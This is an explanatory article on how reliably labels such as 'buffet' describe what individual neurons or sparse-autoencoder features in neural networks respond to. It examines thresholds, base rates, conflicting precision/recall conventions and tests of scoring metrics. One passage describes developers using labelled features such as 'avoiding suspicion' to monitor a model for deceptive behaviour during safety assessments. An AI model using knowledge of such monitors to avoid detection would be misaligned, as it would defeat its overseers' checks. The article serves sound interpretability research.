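# Does a neuron-to-concept mapping that holds 60 percent of the time reliably explain a neural network?

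## What does it mean to say that a neuron stands for a concept?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or the next word, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what the numbers inside it come to mean. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. A common method is to take one small part of the network, collect the inputs that produce a high number there, and describe those inputs with a word. The researcher then says that the part "detects" dogs, or buffets, or the colour blue. This pairing of part and word is a neuron-to-concept mapping, and it rarely holds without exception. If someone reports that it holds 60 percent of the time, a reader needs to know what they counted to interpret the figure.

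In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the practice of matching neurons to concepts to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986, which showed that neurons in a trained network can encode recognisable properties of the things it has learned about. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected text networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length and negation.

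### Neurons, activations and thresholds

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight that training has set, adds the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function. With the common function known as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, the result is

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

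That number is the neuron's activation for the input in question. It carries no name, and any name comes from outside.

The same treatment works for other parts of a network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any part that gives a single number per input. A unit can be a neuron, a weighted combination of neurons (a "direction"), or a channel in an image network. A channel applies the same calculation across the whole image and produces many outputs, so researchers usually average them or take the largest to get a single number. In a language model, the input is often a single token, which is a word or part of a word.

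A neuron's activation varies by degree, but a picture either shows a buffet or does not. To compare the two, researchers usually pick a threshold and call the neuron active when its activation is above that threshold. Some set the threshold at zero, some set it at a fixed share of the highest activation recorded, and some count only the top few percent of activations in their data.

The choice of activation threshold can change the result greatly. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. One of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, neuron 62, is labelled "buffet". With the threshold at zero, this neuron is active on 83.6 percent of buffet images, but also on 32.7 percent of images without a buffet. Raising the threshold to 20 percent of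 the neuron's maximum reduces the share of non-buffet images that activate it to 12.4 percent. The share falls to 3.7 percent at 40 percent of the maximum and 0.8 percent at 60 percent. A higher threshold may also reduce the share of buffet images that activate the neuron, and cannot increase it.

A single threshold can also hide differences between the concepts a neuron responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that in language models, different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes in the same neuron, with little overlap between the ranges. An on/off threshold would record all of these activations as "active".

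### The probing dataset and the concept labels

Nobody can run a network on every possible photograph, so researchers compare activations with concepts on a chosen collection of inputs, called the probing dataset. Any agreement rate is therefore an estimate from a sample, as Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) stress in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. The rate can change with the sample. The buffet figures above come from images that a Google search returned. When Dalal and colleagues repeated the test on ADE20K, a research collection of annotated scenes, with the same neuron, label and zero threshold, the share of non-buffet images that activated the neuron was 40.1 percent instead of 32.7.

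The label "buffet" came from a procedure that Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) describe in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. They fed 1,370 ADE20K images to the network and picked out two sets for each neuron, those that drove it to at least 80 percent of its maximum activation and those that left it at 20 percent or below. A reasoning program then searched some two million categories, taken from Wikipedia, for the one that best fitted the first set while excluding the second. That category became the neuron's label. At that stage the label was a hypothesis, and the team then tested each one on new images. Oikarinen and colleagues make it a general rule that a label should be tested on different inputs from the ones that suggested it.

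The test needs a second ingredient, which is some way of knowing which inputs contain the concept. Researchers draw on four main sources:

- People. Raters look at each input and judge whether the label fits, and the share who agree becomes the input's score.
- Labelled data. Someone has already marked what each input contains, as in Network Dissection, a 2017 method that compared image units with objects marked pixel by pixel.
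- A model's judgement. A second AI system decides how well an input fits the label, as when GPT-4 wrote labels for the neurons of the older GPT-2 XL and then predicted their activations from those labels.
- Inputs generated to order. A text or image generator produces examples of the concept, and the request itself serves as the label.

All four can be wrong about what is in the input. The Google test resembles the last of them but uses a search engine instead of a generator, and it counts any picture returned for "buffet" as a buffet. Missing annotations are also a problem, because they make a neuron look wrong when it was right. ADE20K is richly annotated, but Dalal and colleagues found its annotations too incomplete for the purpose and paid online workers to add missing ones to 1,050 images.

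### From neurons to features

Many neurons respond to more than one concept. In the best-known case, a single neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use the term when two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and altering those activations changes what the network does about both. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons. Concepts then cannot each have their own neuron, so they lie along overlapping directions in the layer, and every neuron takes part in encoding several. If this is correct, even a carefully chosen label such as "cat" will fit only some of a neuron's activations. Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic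 neurons alone do not prove it.

If concepts lie along directions, researchers can look for those directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network, on the activations of one layer. As *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes, an SAE converts the layer's activations x into a usually longer list of numbers a, then uses that list to rebuild an approximation x̂ of the original. In the basic version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation in the list, so it pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature. Many features have a narrower meaning than neurons do, which is why much of the field moved to them after 2023. But researchers still name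 a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most and must check the name against other inputs, so the question of whether a mapping that holds 60 percent of the time is a reliable explanation applies to features as well as neurons.

In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the move had been a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the early evidence for arbitrary mixtures was misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the essay traces the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cats and cars share. Counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues,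 2026), finds neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Others doubt it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. The essay is labelled a "working hypothesis", and the 90 percent figure depends on what its author counts as one job.

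Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. On that view, the inputs that activate a neuron form a concept whether or not any language has a word for it, and a neuron is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. A neuron that detects V shapes would score badly against both "cat" and "car", even though it does one thing consistently. A low agreement rate can therefore mean either that the neuron responds inconsistently or that it responds consistently to something other than what its label describes.

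### Three claims in one sentence

"This neuron detects buffets" sounds like one statement. It contains three:

- The neuron is active on buffets.
- The neuron is active only on buffets.
- The network uses the neuron to handle buffets.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for the word "blue". Its activation must be large whenever the word appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation must move the model's output towards or away from blue-related things.

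Let C be the set of inputs that contain a concept, such as a buffet, and N the set of inputs that activate the neuron. The neuron is active on buffets if C lies inside N, and active only on buffets if N lies inside C. If both hold, the two sets are the same, but either can hold without the other. In the network that Dalal and colleagues studied, neuron 43 comes close to meeting only the first condition. Its label is "central reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a highway. It is active on 95.5 percent of images that show one, but also on 85.0 percent of images that do not. The first percentage is weak evidence of a match on its own, because a neuron that was active on every image would score 100 percent for every concept.

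The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that a part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Testing the second condition, which concerns whether the network uses the neuron, requires changing the activation and watching the output. Observing the neuron is not enough, because it can be active when a concept is present while responding to something else. Yan and colleagues imagine a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays and has a neuron labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings a particular hospital puts on its images. If that hospital supplied most of the X-rays showing opaque lungs, the label would pass a test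 of agreement with the neuron's activations but still mislead a doctor.

A description of when a neuron activates might be accurate and still leave out what the neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that pushes the output towards the name "John", both for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

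No single percentage captures everything that "stands for a concept" can mean. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly every published test of a label is calculated from two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether the concept is present in that input. The resulting score can measure how often the unit is active when the concept is present, how often it is active when the concept is absent, or some combination of the two. Neither list includes what the rest of the network does with the unit's activation, so no score calculated from them, whether 60 percent or 100, can show that the network uses it.

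### Who labels units, and what for

Much of this work aims to describe a network. Goodfire, for instance, publishes a browsable atlas of neurons. Other researchers want to find and repair faults. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of ready-made SAEs for its Gemma models, and hopes it will help outside researchers develop better remedies for hallucinations, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Labels can also be used for monitoring. Dalal and colleagues want to use the active neurons to tell what a network has detected in a given picture, so they worry about a neuron that is also active on a third of the pictures that don't show its concept.

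Developers have also begun to use labelled units when assessing whether a model is safe. Anthropic tried using SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, an outside summary called *White-Box Interpretability* lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An assessor who reports that the "avoiding suspicion" feature stayed inactive throughout a test relies on that label far more than someone browsing a feature atlas does. The question is whether 60 percent agreement between a feature and its label is enough for that use.

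## Sixty percent of what?

A researcher who reports that a mapping from a neuron to a concept such as "buffet" holds 60 percent of the time may mean any of at least five things.

The 60 percent could be the neuron's sensitivity, the share of buffet images that activate it, in which case it misses four buffet images in ten. It could also be the positive predictive value, the share of activating images that show a buffet, in which case four activations in ten come from something else. Sensitivity doesn't measure how the neuron responds to images without a buffet, and positive predictive value doesn't count the buffet images it misses.

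A label can score perfectly on one of these measures and badly on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. The label "dog" is too narrow, but its sensitivity is 100 percent because both dogs activate the neuron. Its positive predictive value is 67 percent because one of the three activating pictures shows a cat. The label "animal" is too broad, but its positive predictive value is 100 percent because every activating picture shows an animal. Its sensitivity is 50 percent because only three of the six animals activate the neuron.

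A third possibility is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of buffet images on which the neuron is active and the share of other images on which it is inactive. Random guessing scores 50 percent, so 60 is only ten points better than chance. Very different neurons can score 60, such as one that is active on every buffet image and 80 percent of other images, or one that is active on 22 percent of buffet images and 2 percent of other images.

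Some studies skip the threshold and calculate a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, between a neuron's real activations and those that a language model predicts from the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that the scores published with GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons are correlations of this kind. A correlation of 0.6 means that a straight-line fit to the predicted activations accounts for 36 percent (0.6 squared) of the variance in the real ones, not 60 percent.

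Finally, 60 percent may be the share of neurons whose labels were accepted, as when raters approve the labels of 60 neurons out of 100. This figure doesn't measure how well any single label fits, and it depends on the pass mark. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) uses a numerical pass mark instead of raters. It applies the labelling method behind the buffet neuron to a different image network and collection of scenes, and counts a label as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the Google images for that label activate the neuron. Of the 64 neurons, 32 passed.

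A neuron could pass no matter how many other images activated it, and the 32 confirmed neurons each activated on 23 to 78 percent of the images for other labels. The neuron for "cars" passed by activating on 97.5 percent of car images, but it also activated on 72.8 percent of the others. On a held-out set of images, its average activation was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for everything else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

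### Two meanings of precision and recall

Papers usually report sensitivity and positive predictive value as "recall" and "precision", terms from information retrieval. If someone searches a library for books about whales, recall is the share of the whale books that the search finds, and precision is the share of the books it finds that are about whales. To apply these terms to a neuron and a label, researchers have to decide which of the two counts as the search, and their choice varies between papers.

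Dalal and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. If the concept is buffets, recall is the share of buffets that activate the neuron (sensitivity), and precision is the share of activating inputs that are buffets (positive predictive value). Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. If the label is "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, the neuron should be active on "2001" and inactive on "pizza". The definitions are then reversed, so precision is the share of inputs matching the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that match the label. Oikarinen and colleagues use Huang and colleagues' definitions. They point out that the common practice of showing people a neuron's most activating images and asking whether the label fits measures only recall in this sense.

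The names of the errors change too. If the neuron stays inactive on "2001", Huang and colleagues count a Type I error, or false positive, because the label wrongly predicted an activation. Anyone who treats the neuron as a detector would call the same event a miss, or false negative.

| Work | What makes the prediction | "Precision" is | "Recall" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues (2024) | the neuron | positive predictive value | sensitivity |
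| Huang and colleagues (2023) | the label | sensitivity | positive predictive value |
| Oikarinen and colleagues (June 2025) | the label | sensitivity | positive predictive value |
| Yan and colleagues (December 2025) | the neuron | positive predictive value | sensitivity |

The last two rows come from the same three researchers, who reversed their formulas within six months. Scores that treat both kinds of error alike, such as F1 and intersection over union, are the same under either convention, but any precision or recall figure needs to be checked against the formula used. For instance, Huang and colleagues give an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 for the labels they examined. Dalal and colleagues would report the same results as a precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.64.

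Confusing the two can cause a much larger error than that. Zhang and colleagues matched written descriptions of concepts to parts of a sparse autoencoder and compared the tokens each covered. On average, the matched part covered 61 percent of the concept's tokens, but only 19 percent of the tokens it covered belonged to the concept. One description, of farming terms, led them to a neuron for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns. Either 61 or 19 percent could truthfully be reported as how often the mapping holds.

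### One unit, many scores

A single example shows how far the scores can differ for one unit and one concept. Yan and colleagues use these four shares to simulate an ordinary concept, with a neuron that counts as active on the top 5 percent of inputs:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Unit inactive | 2% | 93% | 95% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

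If the concept is "buffet" and there are 100 images, five show a buffet. The neuron is active on three of those five and on two images of something else. The scores follow from the four shares:

- Sensitivity = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60
- Positive predictive value = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.60
- Intersection over union = 3 / (3 + 2 + 2) = 0.43
- Correlation = (0.03 × 0.93 − 0.02 × 0.02) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.58
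- Balanced accuracy = (3/5 + 93/95) / 2 = 0.79
- Accuracy = 3 + 93 = 96 percent

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are equal here only because the neuron is active as often as the concept appears, on 5 percent of inputs. If it were active more often, the positive predictive value could fall while the sensitivity stayed at 0.60 or rose.

Intersection over union (IoU) is lower than F1 for any imperfect match, because F1 gives double weight to the cases where the neuron and the concept coincide. The formula is IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so an IoU of 0.60 corresponds to an F1 of 0.75, a considerably better match than the one in this example.

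Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the neuron and the label agree. Here it is 96 percent, mostly because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent on 93 percent of inputs. A useless label that always predicted "this neuron is inactive" would be right on 95 percent. When both the concept and the activations are rare, almost any label has high accuracy.

The label still carries information. A random image shows a buffet 5 percent of the time, the base rate, but an image that activates the neuron shows one 60 percent of the time, twelve times as often. Someone who wants to find buffets in a large collection would save a lot of work by looking only at activating images. They would still be wrong four times in ten if they assumed that any particular activating image showed a buffet.

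### When the concept is rare

The positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the neuron. Let s be the sensitivity, b the base rate, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of inputs without the concept that activate the unit. Then

positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The first term, s × b, is the share of all inputs that are correct detections. The second, f × (1 − b), is the share that are false alarms. As the concept becomes rarer, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second hardly changes.

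Suppose the concept appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs. The sensitivity is still 60 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 2 percent, about the same as before. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and 60 of those activate the unit. Of the other 99,900 inputs, 1,998 also activate it. So 60 of the 2,058 activations, or about 3 percent, occur on inputs that contain the concept.

| Score | Concept in 5% of inputs | Concept in 0.1% of inputs |
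|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 2.9% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Intersection over union | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 98% |
| Accuracy of "never active" | 95% | 98% |
| Rise over the base rate | 12 times | 29 times |

The unit behaves in practically the same way in both columns. Most of its activations now come from something other than the concept, but sensitivity and balanced accuracy don't show this, and accuracy even goes up. Precision is only 2.9 percent, but that is far above the base rate of 0.1 percent, and the ratio between the two has more than doubled. The unit is therefore still useful for narrowing down a search, but nearly useless for deciding that the concept is present.

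Yan and colleagues observe that fine-grained concepts are often this rare, and they simulate such a case. In their simulation, 90 percent of the inputs containing the concept activate the neuron, but only 1.8 percent of the activating inputs contain the concept. The second figure has to be low because of the choice of threshold. If the top 5 percent of inputs count as active and only 0.1 percent contain the concept, even a neuron that activated on every instance of the concept could not have a positive predictive value above 2 percent.

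A test set can push the figure in the other direction. Researchers often collect about as many examples with the concept as without it, since a random sample would contain too few examples of a rare concept. In such a half-and-half set, a unit with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent has a positive predictive value of 97 percent. A reader who expects that value to hold on ordinary inputs, where the concept appears once in a thousand, will be wrong about nearly every detection. Sensitivity and false-alarm rate are safer to apply to another collection, provided that its images with the concept are similar to those in the first, and so are its images without it.

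### How often is a "buffet" detection wrong?

Dalal and colleagues' study of the buffet neuron shows how easily this mistake happens. Earlier tests of their labels mainly checked whether a neuron was active on its concept. In the 2024 study they also measured how often it was active on everything else, and they called this false-alarm rate at a given threshold the label's error margin.

In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) took the three best labels for each of the network's 64 neurons and ran a Google image search for every label. They used the results as the label's target images and compared them with images for other labels that didn't contain the concept. They kept the labels whose target images activated the neuron more than 80 percent of the time, and calculated false-alarm rates at four thresholds. Some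 target images didn't show the intended concept. They mention that a search for "edifice" brought up watches of a model with that name, and that they used the results as they came. If a neuron correctly ignores a watch, the test counts this as a miss and lowers the neuron's measured sensitivity.

Some labels in the error margins look excellent on sensitivity alone. The "central reservation" neuron activates on 95.5 percent of target images but also on 85.0 percent of others, so its balanced accuracy is only 55 percent. If 5 percent of images showed a central reservation, an activation would raise the chance of seeing one to only 5.6 percent. The same neuron activates on 99.4 percent of images for "mountain" and on 88.5 percent of images without one, so sensitivity alone would support either label about equally well.

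Dalal and colleagues expected something like this, because they assume that a network spreads information about a concept over several neurons. They therefore tried groups of neurons with related labels, and counted a group as active only when all its members were active at once. Four neurons had labels related to "skyscraper":

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper images | Other images |
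|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Requiring another neuron to be active can only exclude images, so it removes false alarms but also loses some skyscrapers. The tradeoff is worthwhile here because, at a base rate of 5 percent, the positive predictive value would rise from 9 percent for neuron 22 alone to 24 percent for all four. But the neurons' errors overlap more than chance would predict. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 have individual false-alarm rates of 54.9, 70.4 and 51.6 percent. If their errors were independent, all three would be active together on about 20 percent of images without a skyscraper, but the measured figure is 29 percent.

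The buffet neuron's false-alarm rate is 12.374 percent at a threshold of 20 percent of its maximum activation. Dalal and colleagues conclude that if this rate holds on new images, an activation above the threshold means the network has detected a buffet, and that the detection is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". The same sentence appears in the journal version, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026).

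This conclusion does not follow, because the 12.4 percent is a share of the images without a buffet, not of the images that activate the neuron. Calculating the share of detections that are wrong requires the base rate. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 images show a buffet. Of the 9,900 images without a buffet, 12.374 percent, or 1,225, activate the neuron. Of the 100 with one, at most about 84 activate it, since its sensitivity is 83.6 percent even with the threshold at zero. So 1,225 of some 1,309 detections are wrong, which is over 93 percent.

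For the published reading to be correct, slightly more than half of all images would have to show a buffet. That might be true of a test set in which someone has deliberately collected buffet images, but it is very unlikely for the new images in which Dalal and colleagues would like to identify what the network has detected. An activation makes the odds that an image shows a buffet up to almost seven times as high (83.6 / 12.4), but when buffets are rare, those odds are still low.

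The 12.4 percent figure also depends on the images. To check their error margins, Dalal and colleagues tested whether activations on images without the concept were lower in the newly annotated ADE20K set than on the Google images. Lower activations would suggest that the Google figures are safe upper limits. Between 13 and 23 of the 33 concepts passed, depending on the threshold. "Buffet" did not pass at any threshold. At the threshold that gave 12.4 percent on Google images, its false-alarm rate on ADE20K was 25.8 percent. But at this threshold, the ADE20K rate was lower than the Google rate for 28 of the 33 concepts. A second test, on the concepts as a group, also supported the error margins, but it included only concepts that had passed the first.

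With 25.8 percent instead of 12.4, and buffets still in 1 percent of images, about 97 percent of detections would be wrong. A more direct way to measure this is to collect inputs that activate the neuron, drawn from the kind of material people will use it on, and check each one for the concept. Huang and colleagues did this for language. They searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words matched the label.

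## Which agreement scores can tell a right label from a wrong one?

Checking activating inputs one by one, as Huang and colleagues did, gives a good estimate of a label's positive predictive value. But it doesn't show whether a different label would fit the unit better. Someone choosing between "buffet", "food" and "wedding reception" needs a score that is highest for the right label, and different scores often favour different labels. *DECODE* (2026), which examines failures in automatic labelling of SAE features, points out that users have no reliable guidance on which score to prefer. Oikarinen and colleagues tried to provide such guidance by testing the scores.

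Nearly every test compares two lists, which the NeuronEval framework treats as vectors. The activation vector a holds the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector c records whether the concept is present in each input, as 1 or 0 for labelled data, or as a fraction if, say, two out of three raters saw a buffet. An evaluation is a formula that turns the two vectors into one number. If both contain only ones and zeros, a·c (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) counts the inputs on which the unit is active and the concept is present. Positive predictive value divides this count by Σa, sensitivity divides it by Σc, and IoU divides it by Σa + Σc − a·c, where Σ adds up a vector's entries.

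Many tests that look unrelated differ only in their scoring formula and in what counts as one entry. An entry is a pixel in Network Dissection and a token in the test of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 earlier studies into the framework and compare 18 scores. A few tests don't fit. For example, the test for MILAN, a 2022 labelling method, compares the wording of a label with a description that people wrote. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this comparison unreliable because many units have no single correct description.

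### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The neuron from the previous section that is active only on two dogs and a cat has an obvious right label: "pet". With the pictures in the order dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo, its activation vector is 1 1 1 0 0 0. Four candidate labels score as follows:

| Label | Concept vector | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
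| dog | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Positive predictive value is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and sensitivity is perfect for every label except "animal". IoU is the only score that is highest for "pet" alone. Searching a large vocabulary for the label with the highest positive predictive value could return "thing", which fits every input that activates any unit.

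Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most faulty labels are too narrow or too broad. The label "cat" is too narrow for a polysemantic unit that responds to cats and cars, and "bird" is too broad for a unit that is active only on flying birds.

### Two sanity checks

Finding a broader and a narrower label for thousands of units would be slow, so the researchers damage the right label at random instead. The procedure for each unit and score is:

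1. Calculate the score for the right label.
2. For the missing-labels check, go through the inputs marked as containing the concept and erase each mark with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow. Calculate the score again.
3. For the extra-labels check, restore the original marks and add about as many again on randomly chosen other inputs. This imitates a label that is too broad. Calculate the score again.
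4. With the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, record for each check whether it fell by more than 0.001.

A score passes if it drops for more than 90 percent of units on both checks. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers, a network that recognises features of birds, and two versions of the language model GPT-2. They also required a score to pass on simulated ideal units, which are active exactly when the concept is present.

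Three of the scores need a definition:

- **Cosine similarity** is a·c divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It equals the correlation if each vector's average is subtracted first.
- **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random input with the concept produces a higher activation than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **AUPRC** (area under the precision-recall curve) starts by ranking the inputs by how strongly the concept is present. At each point down the ranking, one notes what share of the inputs so far activate the unit, and what share of all activating inputs have appeared. Plotting these two shares against each other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 if all the activating inputs come first.

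If c contains only ones and zeros, AUPRC equals the positive predictive value times the sensitivity, plus a small term for activating inputs that the label misses. For the simulated neuron in the previous section, where both values are 60 percent, AUPRC is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38.

The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell, averaged over the eight settings:

| Score | Half the labels erased | As many labels added | Result |
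|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Positive predictive value (most active inputs only) | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
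| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

A score based only on the most active inputs can never pass the extra-labels check, because adding labels can't lower the share of those inputs that have one. Sensitivity fails the missing-labels check. Removing labels at random leaves a smaller but still representative sample of the concept, so the share of labeled inputs that activate the unit rises about as often as it falls. Versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that treat the activation, rather than the concept, as the truth pass the missing-labels check but fail the extra-labels check.

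The averages hide weaker results in one setting. On the final-layer neurons of a network that classifies places, erasing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57 percent of neurons, and AUPRC for 84 percent. Correlation has the strongest record of the five scores, since it fell for at least 97 percent of units on both checks in every setting. IoU may also have had an advantage in the two settings that used hidden neurons, because the right labels for those neurons are unknown and the researchers used the label with the highest IoU.

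Randomly altered labels might not closely resemble the mistakes people make, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels check on 1,000 ImageNet classes, replacing each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning. Correlation fell for 99.6 percent of neurons, positive predictive value fell for none, and the same five scores passed as before.

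### Why rare concepts cause most failures

An ideal unit matches its concept exactly, so every score starts at 1. If the concept appears in a share b of inputs, erasing half the labels creates disagreements on b/2 of the inputs and lowers accuracy by b/2. Doubling the labels creates disagreements on b of the inputs and lowers accuracy by b. If the concept is in half of all inputs, the drops are 0.25 and 0.5. If it is in one input out of 1,000, they are 0.0005 and 0.001, so accuracy is almost the same for the right label and for one that misses half of the inputs containing the concept.

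Balanced accuracy has the same problem on one of the two checks. Removing half the marks moves the affected inputs into the group without the concept. If the concept is rare, they make up too little of that group to change the score much, and it falls by only 0.00025 at a base rate of 0.1 percent. On both checks, IoU falls by 0.5 and F1 by a third at any base rate, because neither formula counts inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 when the concept is rare.

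Adding 994 pictures of furniture to the six animals has the same effect. If the pet neuron is inactive on all the furniture, the accuracy of "dog" rises from 0.83 to 0.999 and that of "animal" from 0.50 to 0.997. Their IoUs stay at 0.67 and 0.50.

The real units follow this pattern. In the bird data, every concept appears in at least 5 percent of images, and damaging the labels lowered accuracy for 87 to 100 percent of units. In ImageNet, each class covers 0.1 percent of images, and erasing half the labels did not lower accuracy by the required amount for any unit. Training pushes SAE features to be active only rarely, so scores that can't handle rare concepts are especially unsuitable for them.

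These calculations also help interpret a figure like 60 percent. A label that misses half of a unit's activations but is otherwise perfect has an F1 of 0.67, so a label with an F1 of 0.60 is a worse match.

### Mixing top-activating and random inputs

Scoring a label on every input is expensive if a person or a large language model has to judge each one. Many studies of language models therefore use top-and-random sampling, which draws half of the test inputs from those that activate the unit most and the other half at random. The test of GPT-4's labels and Anthropic's early tests of SAE features both used this method. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. Correlation passes both checks on the full data, but with this sampling it fell for 87.8 percent of units when labels were missing and for only 60.3 percent when there were extra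 labels.

A small random sample rarely includes the inputs that would show that a label for a rare concept is too broad. If a concept appears in 0.1 percent of inputs and its label is twice as broad as it should be, the label wrongly covers another 0.1 percent. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of those is about 2.5 percent. In the simulation of ideal units at that base rate, the score fell in a similar share of trials, 2.7 percent. The score therefore depends mostly on the most active inputs, and it favours broad labels much as positive predictive value does. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels whose published correlations were very high.

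Inputs generated to show a concept cause the opposite bias. The generated buffet pictures count as buffets and all other pictures count as non-buffets, although some of those may show a buffet. The concept vector is therefore missing labels, and researchers tend to choose scores that don't change when labels are missing, such as AUC or the difference in average activation between the two groups. Those scores can't detect a label that is too narrow. Huang and colleagues addressed this by measuring sensitivity on generated inputs and positive predictive value on natural ones, then combining them into F1. Another remedy is to report several scores. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which proposes a labelling method for image neurons, reports the average activation on generated images, a measure of how well activations separate those from random images, and a correlation on real images.

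### Units whose function is known

A score that passes the checks reacts to damage, but it may still fail to pick the right label from a long list. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function is known in advance, mainly neurons in the final layer. Each of these corresponds to one class in an image classifier, or to one possible next token in a language model.

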